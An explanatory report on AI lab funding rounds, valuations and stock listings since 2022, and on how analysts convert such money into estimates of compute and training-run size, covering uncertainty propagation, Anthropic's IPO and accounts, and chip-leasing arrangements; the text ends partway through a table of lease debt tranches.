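# AI lab funding since 2022 and what it implies about compute and models in development

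## The steps from funding to a trained model

AI labs are companies, or divisions of larger companies, that develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are the largest in the United States. In a funding round, a company raises money by selling new shares or convertible notes. A big round for an AI lab in 2022 raised hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a round of $122 billion. Anthropic (2026) put the combined gross proceeds of its November 2026 stock-market listing and a concurrent private share sale at about $119.5 billion.

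Many people infer from such sums that much larger models must be in development, and the labs encourage this inference. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "More compute drives more intelligent models". The industry uses "compute" to mean both computing capacity and the calculation done with it.

Inferring a model's capability from a lab's funding depends on two claims, one about scale and one about capability. The first is that more money buys more compute, and that a lab with more compute carries out larger training runs, the long calculations that produce models. Bills, chip prices and power figures can support or undermine this claim. The second is that the model from a larger run will be able to do more. Evidence on this claim has to come from models' test results and how those results have changed as training runs grew. Financial data, however good, bear on capability only through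 scale.

OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the money, chips and training runs behind AI. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, and it outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI attributed this to new training methods.

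### Training, running and the units

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually longest phase, a computer gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters using example answers and tasks that a program or a person can score.

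Inference is running a trained model. The model's parameters stay fixed while it computes an answer to a question, one word or part of a word at a time. Labs run inference for customers and also during post-training, when a model has to attempt tasks before the lab can score its answers.

Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, far too many for an ordinary processor, so labs use AI chips that do thousands of them at once. An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, draws about 1.45 kilowatts including its share of the server and network, roughly as much as a small electric heater. All of that power turns into heat, which a cooling system must remove. People therefore measure a lab's capacity either in chips or in electrical power.

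One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. FLOP measure an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance driven, while FLOP per second is a speed. The H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with coarser 8-bit numbers. No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they wait for data and for one another. The fraction of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training at two Chinese labs.

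Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e. Using 16-bit speeds instead would rarely change the ratio between chips. H100e figures are based on chip specifications, so real performance can differ.

A gigawatt of capacity means data centres whose equipment can draw a billion watts at once. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have supplied about 1.5 million average American homes, by the comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the age of the chips. From the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a gigawatt of H100s comes to about 690,000 H100e, a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200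 chips to about 1.2 million, and a gigawatt of a mix typical of late 2025 to around 945,000. Some companies count only the computing equipment in their capacity figures, while others count the whole building, including its cooling. The whole building can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment alone.

The size of a training run is usually compared with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI never published how much compute it used, but Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, and marks the estimate as low-precision. A single H100 at 30% utilisation would need about 2,200 years for that much calculation. About 8,500 of them would need 95 days, close to the time OpenAI took with older chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater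 site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs of this size a month. Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, took about 4.6×10^26 FLOP, or 22 times as much as GPT-4.

"Twenty-two times GPT-4" refers only to the amount of computation used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a run of GPT-4's size today would produce a much better model than GPT-4. Where a developer gives no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose training compute was known. Citing these estimates as proof that compute produces high scores is circular, because they were derived from the scores.

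### The chain and its unknowns

Between an investor's money and a model that people can use lie several conversions:

money raised or earned → compute spending → chips in operation → research share → final training run → capability → release

**From money to compute spending.** The main unknown is how much of the funding goes on compute, and over how many years. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But investors need not have supplied that money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion, more than the $8.945 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An outsider therefore could not have worked out the size of the compute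 bill, or an upper limit on it, from funding rounds alone.

Valuation is an even poorer guide. It is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and a lab cannot spend it. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reported that the listing price of $83 valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic received no extra cash to spend on chips when its shares reached $114.99 on the first day of trading, which put the company above $2 trillion for a while, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

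**From spending to chips in operation.** OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Outsiders don't know the price they pay. At $2 per chip per hour, a billion dollars a year rents the equivalent of about 57,000 H100s around the clock. At $1.50 it rents 76,000, and at $3 it rents 38,000. Denain and Wu consider that whole price range plausible. It is also hard to tell when chips start operating, because a delivered chip may wait months for a finished building and a power connection.

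**From chips to the research share.** A lab divides its chips between serving customers and research, which covers experiments, data generation and training. The split is uncertain and changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute budget on research in 2024, or roughly three-quarters. In 2025 the share was closer to half. If a lab's products suddenly sell well, it can have more chips in total but a smaller share of them available for research.

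**From research to the final training run.** The final training run produces the model that a lab releases. Before it, labs use compute on smaller trial runs, failed ideas and models that nobody outside ever sees. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of research compute spending. Those fractions cover all the models released over roughly a year, so the largest single run took a smaller share. Labs rarely disclose how much compute they chose to put into one run.

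**From the run to capability.** This step goes from training compute, measured in FLOP, to what the model can do. The unknown is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. GPT-5 shows that efficiency can improve fast enough to outweigh a smaller run.

**From capability to release.** A finished model may go on sale within weeks, stay in internal use or never appear. The lab's decision depends on safety tests, the cost of running the model and what competitors have just released, and is hard to predict from the lab's funding.

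### How the errors multiply

Suppose a lab raises $20 billion, and an outsider wants to estimate the largest training run the money will pay for in the coming year. The values below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Assumed value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money spent on compute this year | 50% | $10 billion |
| Price of one H100e for an hour | $2 | 5 billion H100e-hours |
| Share of compute used for research | 50% | 2.5 billion H100e-hours |
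| Share of research compute in the largest run | 10% | 250 million H100e-hours |
| Utilisation | 30% | 2.7×10^26 FLOP |

The last row multiplies the hours by 3,600 seconds, by 10^15 FLOP per second and by 0.3. The answer is about 13 times GPT-4.

Each of the five values could realistically be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so the price might be $3 or $1.33. Epoch AI allows about as much uncertainty in most of its estimates of chip sales. If all five errors push the result the same way, they multiply to 1.5^5, or about 7.6. The run could then be as small as 3.6×10^25 FLOP, less than twice GPT-4's compute, or as large as 2×10^27, nearly a hundred times GPT-4's.

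Independent errors partly cancel, because all five are unlikely to point the same way. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the typical total error of equal and independent steps grows with the square root of their number. If each of the five steps is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the total is uncertain by a factor of 1.5^√5, or about 2.5, which gives a range of 5 to 32 times GPT-4. If each factor of 1.5 marks a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the factor of 2.5 also marks a 90% range.

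Which figure applies depends on where the inputs came from. The spending figure and the research share may both come from one optimistic leak, in which case both are wrong. Denain and Wu allow for this kind of shared error. They treat chip prices and utilisation as market-wide conditions, so each round of their calculation applies one price and one utilisation to every model. Otherwise the errors would seem to average out across models when they would not. The analyst can also introduce a shared error. Someone who hopes for a large answer and picks a value from the high end of the plausible range at every step ends up 7.6 times too high, even though no single assumption is absurd.

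In practice, some steps are more uncertain than others, and the most uncertain one adds the most to the combined uncertainty. For MiniMax, one of the two Chinese labs, Denain and Wu put the final runs' share of research spending at 12.2% after excluding its video models, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%, or a factor of about 1.9 either way. Widening one of the five invented steps from a factor of 1.5 to 2 raises the combined factor for independent errors from 2.5 to 2.9. Making another step certain would then lower it only to about 2.7.

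Because the errors are unequal and partly linked, analysts combine them using a Monte Carlo simulation, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes. The program draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results bound a 90% range. Epoch AI acknowledges that the inputs still involve some guesswork, and the simulation cannot remove it.

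Removing steps from the estimate improves it more than refining the arithmetic does. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its computing, so an outsider can start from the 1.9 gigawatts it had in late 2025 and skip the funding, the compute budget and the rental price. From that figure, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, so both ends of the range are within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate. The outsider still has to guess the share of compute used for research, the largest run's part of that share, and the utilisation.

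## The funding record since 2022 and what each figure contains

When a lab has not disclosed its power capacity, outsiders have to start with its funding to estimate its compute. Companies and journalists use "raised" to describe cash in the bank, promises that depend on future sales, cloud credits, and even the proceeds from shares that employees sold for their own benefit. A funding figure can therefore be ambiguous, even though it is an exact sum and looks firmer than a chip estimate.

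### Rounds and listings, 2022 to 2026

The table lists the main transactions of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. "Raised" means the announced amount of new money for the lab, even if the investor paid later or in kind. Valuations are post-money, so they include the money just raised. Companies name successive rounds by letter, so Series C follows Series B. A dagger marks figures from press reports. The others come from the companies, their investors or their banks.

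| Date | Raised | Valuation | Main investors | Kind of transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Jan 2023 | $10bn† | $29bn† | Microsoft | Multi-year investment, partly cloud credits |
| Feb 2024 | none | $86bn† | Thrive Capital | Secondary sale |
| Oct 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank | Funding round |
| Mar 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | SoftBank | Funding round in instalments |
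| Oct 2025 | none | $500bn† | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others | Secondary sale |
| Mar 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Funding round, partly conditional |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Apr 2022 | $0.58bn | undisclosed | Sam Bankman-Fried | Series B |
| Early 2023 | $0.3bn† | undisclosed | Google | Purchase of a stake |
| May 2023 | $0.45bn | $4.1bn† | Spark Capital, Google | Series C |
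| Sep 2023 | up to $4bn | undisclosed | Amazon | Convertible notes in instalments |
| Oct 2023 | up to $2bn† | undisclosed | Google | Investment in instalments |
| Early 2024 | $0.75bn† | $18.4bn† | Menlo Ventures | Series D |
| Nov 2024 | $4bn | undisclosed | Amazon | Convertible notes in instalments |
| Jan 2025 | $1bn† | undisclosed | Google | Further investment |
| Mar 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | Lightspeed | Series E |
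| Sep 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | Series F |
| Feb 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | GIC, Coatue | Series G |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Private investors | Series H |
| Nov 2026 | $117.6bn | about $1,500bn† | The public; seven suppliers | Listing and private placement |
| **xAI** | | | | |
| May 2024 | $6bn | $24bn | Valor, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | Series B |
| Dec 2024 | $6bn | about $50bn† | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Nvidia | Series C |
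| Jul 2025 | $5bn | undisclosed | Undisclosed | Share sale, alongside $5bn of debt |
| Jan 2026 | $20bn | about $230bn† | Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia | Series E |
| Feb 2026 | none | $250bn† | SpaceX | Takeover paid in shares |
| Jun 2026 | $85.7bn | SpaceX as a whole | The public | Listing of the parent company |

OpenAI entered this period with about $3 billion from Microsoft. Of that, $1 billion dated from 2019, and the rest became public only through press reports in January 2023. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2026 round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* gives the terms of Anthropic's February 2026 round. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion. The table omits this promise because part of the money arrived in the February round and would be counted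 twice.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, can be used to check the table's older rows. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, including $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of that year, so about $30.3 billion came before 2026. Anthropic's rows up to September 2025 add up to $29.6 billion, or $29.7 billion with a small round in 2021. The gap is only 2%, so the table is unlikely to have missed a large deal or counted one twice. For 2026, the February and May rounds total $95 billion, nearly $16 billion less than the financing total, so a list of named rounds understates what Anthropic took in.

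xAI's rows rest more heavily on press reports, and its last row needs a different warning. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed, according to 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on Anthropic's listing. SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, and nobody outside can tell how much of the sum will go to AI. Crediting xAI with all of it would make the lab look about as well funded as OpenAI.

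Plans and talks that have not brought in any money do not belong in a funding table. Two examples are OpenAI's confidential filing for a listing on June 8, 2026 (PitchBook, 2026) and the $1.25 trillion valuation it now seeks from private investors, which it has lowered since filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

### Growth in money and growth in valuation

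The money a lab raises directly affects what it can buy. Its valuation affects this only when it next sells shares, since a higher price lets it raise the same sum by selling fewer of them. Money raised and valuations have grown at different rates. The next table shows, in billions of dollars, the sum of the rows for each calendar year and the last valuation known at the end of that year.

| | OpenAI raised | Anthropic raised | OpenAI valuation | Anthropic valuation |
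|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 6.75 | 29 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 6.6 | 4.75 | 157 | 18.4 |
| 2025 | 40 | 17.5 | 500 | 183 |
| 2026 | 122 | 212.6 | 852 | 1,500 |
| Average yearly growth | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 3.1 times | 7.2 times |

Together the two labs raised 20 times as much in 2026 as in 2023, growing 2.7-fold a year. Their combined valuation rose 71-fold, or 4.1-fold a year. Using valuation as a proxy for spending power would therefore have overstated the growth in spending power over those three years by a factor of about 3.6, which is more than the total uncertainty of a typical estimate with five independent steps.

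The annual totals are erratic. OpenAI raised three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while its valuation rose by 70%. Anthropic raised 30% less in 2024 than in 2023, while its valuation more than quadrupled. Part of this is because the totals count money when it was announced rather than when it was paid. Amazon announced its first $4 billion investment in Anthropic in September 2023, but paid $1.25 billion that year and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Google initially paid only $500 million of its $2 billion. Counted by date of payment, Anthropic's funding rose steeply, from about $2.5 billion in 2023 to as much as $9 billion in 2024.

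Growth rates also depend on which valuation is used. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation comes from a sale of employees' shares in October 2025, and the table implies that its valuation grew 3.2 times in 2025 and 1.7 times in 2026. Using the $300 billion valuation from its last funding round instead gives growth of 1.9 times in 2025 and 2.8 times in 2026. Neither series is a good basis for a forecast, because more than half of Anthropic's money for 2026 came from its stock-market debut, which is a one-time event.

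### One listing and its several totals

Within two days of Anthropic pricing its shares, headlines had reported four different totals for the amount it raised, all of them correct: $81.3 billion, $107.3 billion, $93.5 billion and $119.5 billion.

On November 10, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The top of that range would have raised $64.3 billion, the figure given in ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). Large investors then ordered about $400 billion of shares, and Anthropic increased both the number and the price. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) rounds this to $81 billion.

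The next total, $107.3 billion, includes a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the public offering price, and Bloomberg counted the two sales together (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*). Two days later the underwriters, the banks that handled the offering, used their right to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic for $12.2 billion. This raised the public offering to $93.5 billion and the whole transaction to $119.5 billion.

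| Component | Shares | Proceeds at $83 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 956.4 million | $79.4bn | $79.4bn |
| Existing shares sold by holders | 23.6 million | $2.0bn | $81.3bn |
| Private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0bn | $107.3bn |
| Underwriters' option | 147.0 million | $12.2bn | $119.5bn |

The second row is a secondary sale within the listing by the seven co-founders, who kept the proceeds. Radar Digital calculated in *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026) that Anthropic's own share was about $117.6 billion before fees. That is the figure to use for a compute estimate. Using $119.5 billion would overstate it by under 2%, while using the $81.3 billion headline figure would leave out nearly a third of the money.

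Valuation headlines also conflicted. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, at $97, yet Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported a lower figure. The two valuations probably use different share counts. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 18 billion shares for the first and 13.4 billion for the second. The larger count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive but do not yet hold.

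Issuing new shares also inflates the rise in valuation between rounds. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between May and November, from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion, but its share price rose by 41%. Most of the difference is the money Anthropic had just raised, which the valuation includes.

### From the headline to spendable money

Amazon's accounts show how far a lab's valuation can exceed the cash it has raised. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and must restate its value when a new price appears. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded "upward adjustments of approximately $50.5 billion" to one class of its Anthropic shares, according to a filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic received no cash from that adjustment. By the end of September Amazon valued its whole stake at $238.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is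 far more than the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised from all its investors up to June.

Secondary sales cause a similar confusion, because press reports describe them in the same terms as funding rounds. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. In October 2025, investors again paid $6.6 billion for OpenAI shares, but they bought them from current and former employees, so the company received no money to spend on chips. Someone who adds up the headlines would count $13.2 billion, twice what OpenAI received. A secondary sale can still matter to a lab, since employees who can sell some shares may be less inclined to leave.

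Instalments and conditions are harder to find. OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 began with $10 billion, and the remaining $30 billion was due by the end of the year. SoftBank could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by then. OpenAI made the change in October and SoftBank paid in full, so the $40 billion figure proved correct, but half of it had depended on the restructuring for seven months. Amazon's $50 billion in the 2026 round started with $15 billion, and the other $35 billion was subject to conditions.

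Anthropic has similar arrangements. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus, that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's later payments depend on milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out both the targets and the capacity units, so outsiders can't judge how likely the money is to arrive. Such sums are best kept in a separate column until the lab or the investor reports a payment.

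Some funding comes as cloud credits instead of cash. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment was computing on Microsoft's cloud. Credits convert into compute more directly than cash does, because the lab cannot spend them on salaries. They also tie the lab to one supplier's chips and prices. A billion dollars of credit at list price may buy fewer chip-hours than a billion in cash would after a negotiated discount.

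The largest arrangement of this sort in Rijo's account involves Broadcom, which helps to design and supply Google's AI chips. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent by issuing notes, which are promises to pay later. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt. The contract rules out any cash payment to Anthropic under the notes, so Anthropic gets the use of the chips but no cash. An analyst who adds the $42 billion to Anthropic's cash and converts the total into chips at a rental price will double-count only if they also count the leased chips separately, which is easy to do when the notes and the chips are reported in different articles.

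Broadcom also bought shares in Anthropic's private placement, as did AMD, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. All of them make chips or memory, or rent out computing capacity, and Anthropic will spend part of their $26 billion on orders from the same industry. Google and Microsoft can expect to receive far more than they invested. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

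OpenAI had the same relationship with Microsoft, and it was larger relative to OpenAI's size. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, went to Microsoft.

Critics often call it circular when a chip supplier invests in a lab that buys its chips. This has limited bearing on compute estimates, because the lab can buy as many chips with a supplier's money as with the same amount from any other investor. It matters more when a funding round is used as evidence of what independent investors believe. The supplier gains from the lab's orders even if its shares in the lab do badly, so its investment is weaker evidence of the lab's prospects. An analyst who adds the labs' funding to the suppliers' own investment budgets will also count some of the same dollars twice.

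Tracing these ties requires filings from both parties. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both parties named. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to "a private company". The prospectus section on major shareholders covers voting shares, so it doesn't show the non-voting shares that Amazon and Google hold. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that non-voting class as "primarily strategic business partners". Suppliers' totals are large but hard to break down by company. The Information reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had disclosed $99 billion of equity investments across all the companies in which it holds shares.

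### An $80.7 billion loss and the notes behind it

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operations lost $693 million, less than a hundredth of that amount. ABC News was wrong to take the net loss as "indicating the scale of its spending".

Most of the loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may convert the loan into 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the share price rises to $300, the note is worth $3 billion. Until the investor converts the note, the company records it as a debt, and the accounting treatment Anthropic uses requires the company to restate that debt at its current value. The company therefore records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. The debt disappears once the investor takes the shares.

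This makes the reported loss grow when the company does well. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives the components for the half-year:

| First half of 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Operating expenses | −17.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Non-cash charges on other financial instruments | −8.7 |
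| Everything else, by subtraction | +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

The last addition is probably mostly interest on the company's cash. The charge of $8.7 billion is also easy to misread. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, correctly set aside the $72.4 billion but attributed the remainder to computing, staff and research. Parekh traces almost all of that remainder to further revaluations of a different item, agreements under which investors will buy notes.

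The figures in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison can be used to test this explanation. Amazon holds all of Anthropic's outstanding notes, which Anthropic valued at $130.5 billion at the end of September, or $70.91 for each share they convert into. That implies about 1.84 billion shares, so each extra dollar on the share price should add about $1.84 billion to the loss. Investors in the May round paid $58.90 a share, so the $12.01 rise by the end of September should have produced a charge of about $22 billion. Anthropic's charge was $94.3 billion for the first nine months and $72.4 billion for the first half, which leaves $21.9 billion for the third quarter. The expected and actual charges nearly match, which leaves no room for hidden spending.

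Amazon valued the same notes on the same day at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did. Some gap is normal because the two companies use different methods, but a gap this large shows that the loss depends on an estimate as well as a price.

Amazon will receive shares worth far more than it lent, and the other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as effectively converted already, which would make the restated debt a formality. Whether the notes count as debt or equity hardly matters for estimating compute, because dilution changes who owns Anthropic but not its budget for chips.

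Anthropic "roughly broke even", but its results varied from quarter to quarter. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, which implies a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the third-quarter loss. Two unusual expenses contributed to it: $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at prices well above those in the company's long-term contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

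OpenAI's accounts have the same structure as Anthropic's but lead to a different conclusion. The earlier Cape Fear Advisors analysis put OpenAI's net loss at $60.4 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion. About $40 billion of the net loss lies below the operating line. But the operating loss alone was 1.6 times revenue, and investors had to cover most of it. The operating result and the cash flow are the figures to check first for any lab.

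### Why most of the money was still there

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Some articles give $112.4 billion, which covers cash and cash equivalents but omits about $19 billion in short-term investments that the company could also spend.

Timing explains much of this. Investors supplied $110.8 billion in the six months before that date, and $65 billion of it came from a round announced on May 28. No lab could have spent that much on computing in a month, because the chips and buildings did not exist yet.

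The other reason is that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Franzen notes that the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers helped, so the underlying surplus was probably smaller. Ignoring equipment purchases and other small flows, these figures suggest that Anthropic had about $17 billion at the start of the year, and so had used about $13 billion of investors' money by then.

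Mowshowitz sums this up as "Anthropic has spent very little money." That is true of investors' money, because revenue covered Anthropic's large compute bill. Treating the $141 billion raised as already spent on chips would overestimate the company's computing several times over. The unspent cash does not show that Anthropic had no need for it, since in November the company reported commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over the coming years.

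Adding the $117.6 billion raised in the listing and the third quarter's operating cash flow of about $2.7 billion to the June balance gives roughly $250 billion, before accounting for fees, equipment purchases and any other financing. This is a projection from published figures, and the company's next accounts will replace it.

OpenAI appears to be using up cash faster than Anthropic. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, which would make it about $13.6 billion, though differences in accounting limit the comparison. If the whole loss were cash, losses at that rate would use up the $122 billion round in nine quarters. Two labs that raise equal amounts can therefore have very different sums left for the next generation of chips.

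### Labs without rounds

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are not in the funding table because they have no investors of their own. Each is a division of a company that earns large profits from advertising and other businesses, and the parent pays for its computers. The nearest public equivalent to a funding round is the parent's capital expenditure, which Alphabet and Meta report every quarter. This is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and land.

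| Capital expenditure, billion dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |

Early in 2026, Alphabet forecast capital expenditure of $175 to $185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115 to $135 billion. A list of AI funding rounds would include none of this spending. Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 was about three times the total Anthropic had raised by the end of that year.

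Capital expenditure is better evidence than a funding round in that the company has already spent the money, mostly on equipment. But it is worse in other ways, because Alphabet's and Meta's totals include the servers behind Google Search, YouTube and Instagram, and neither company reports its AI lab's spending separately. Alphabet also builds data centres for its cloud customers, and Anthropic is one of the largest. A Google chip that Anthropic rents appears in both Alphabet's capital expenditure and estimates of Anthropic's computing, so an industry total must count it only once.

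The accounting period also differs. Alphabet records the full price of a server when it buys it and then uses it for years, while a lab that rents pays by the hour. A billion dollars of capital expenditure therefore represents a different amount of computing from a billion dollars of rent in the same year, and the purchased servers will still be running after the rental contract ends. xAI has also been a division of a larger company since SpaceX took it over in February 2026. Its chip supply now depends on SpaceX's budget, and its own last funding round, in January, becomes a weaker guide to that supply each quarter.

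## How labs turn funding into computing capacity

Alphabet and Meta buy most of their own servers, but OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies to pay for the chips and buildings up front. The two labs pay those companies back over several years from revenue or investors' money, so they can use far more hardware than they could afford to buy outright.

### Renting, leasing and building

Renting from a cloud provider is the oldest method. The provider buys the chips, houses and powers them, and charges the lab for their use. The lab reserves chips, network bandwidth and storage but doesn't own them, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. Some contracts are much harder for the lab to leave than others. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, but either side can leave with 90 days'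 notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic is therefore committed to only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion.

In a chip lease, a company set up for that single deal, called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to the lab. The lab owes rent for the whole term even if it leaves the chips idle. The chips also need a building with a power connection.

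Labs can obtain that building in a similar way. A developer borrows against the rent it expects, builds the data centre and leases it to the lab. In Anthropic's version, called "Anthropic Direct", partners find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab that is "building data centres" may therefore own neither the land nor the servers.

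| Route | Who pays up front | What the lab owes | Who loses if the lab stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | The cloud provider | A price for use, often with a minimum | The cloud provider |
| Chip lease | Lenders to an SPV | Rent for a fixed term | The lenders and any guarantor |
| Dedicated data centre | The developer and its lenders | Rent once the building is ready | The developer, the lenders and any guarantor |
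| Outright purchase | The lab or its parent | Only running costs | Nobody else |

### Anthropic's lease of a gigawatt of chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Campbell Hutcheson, describes the best-documented chip lease. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) called AI XPV Platform. The SPV is buying more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the racks of chips sold.

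The debt has three tranches, or classes of lender with different rights.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
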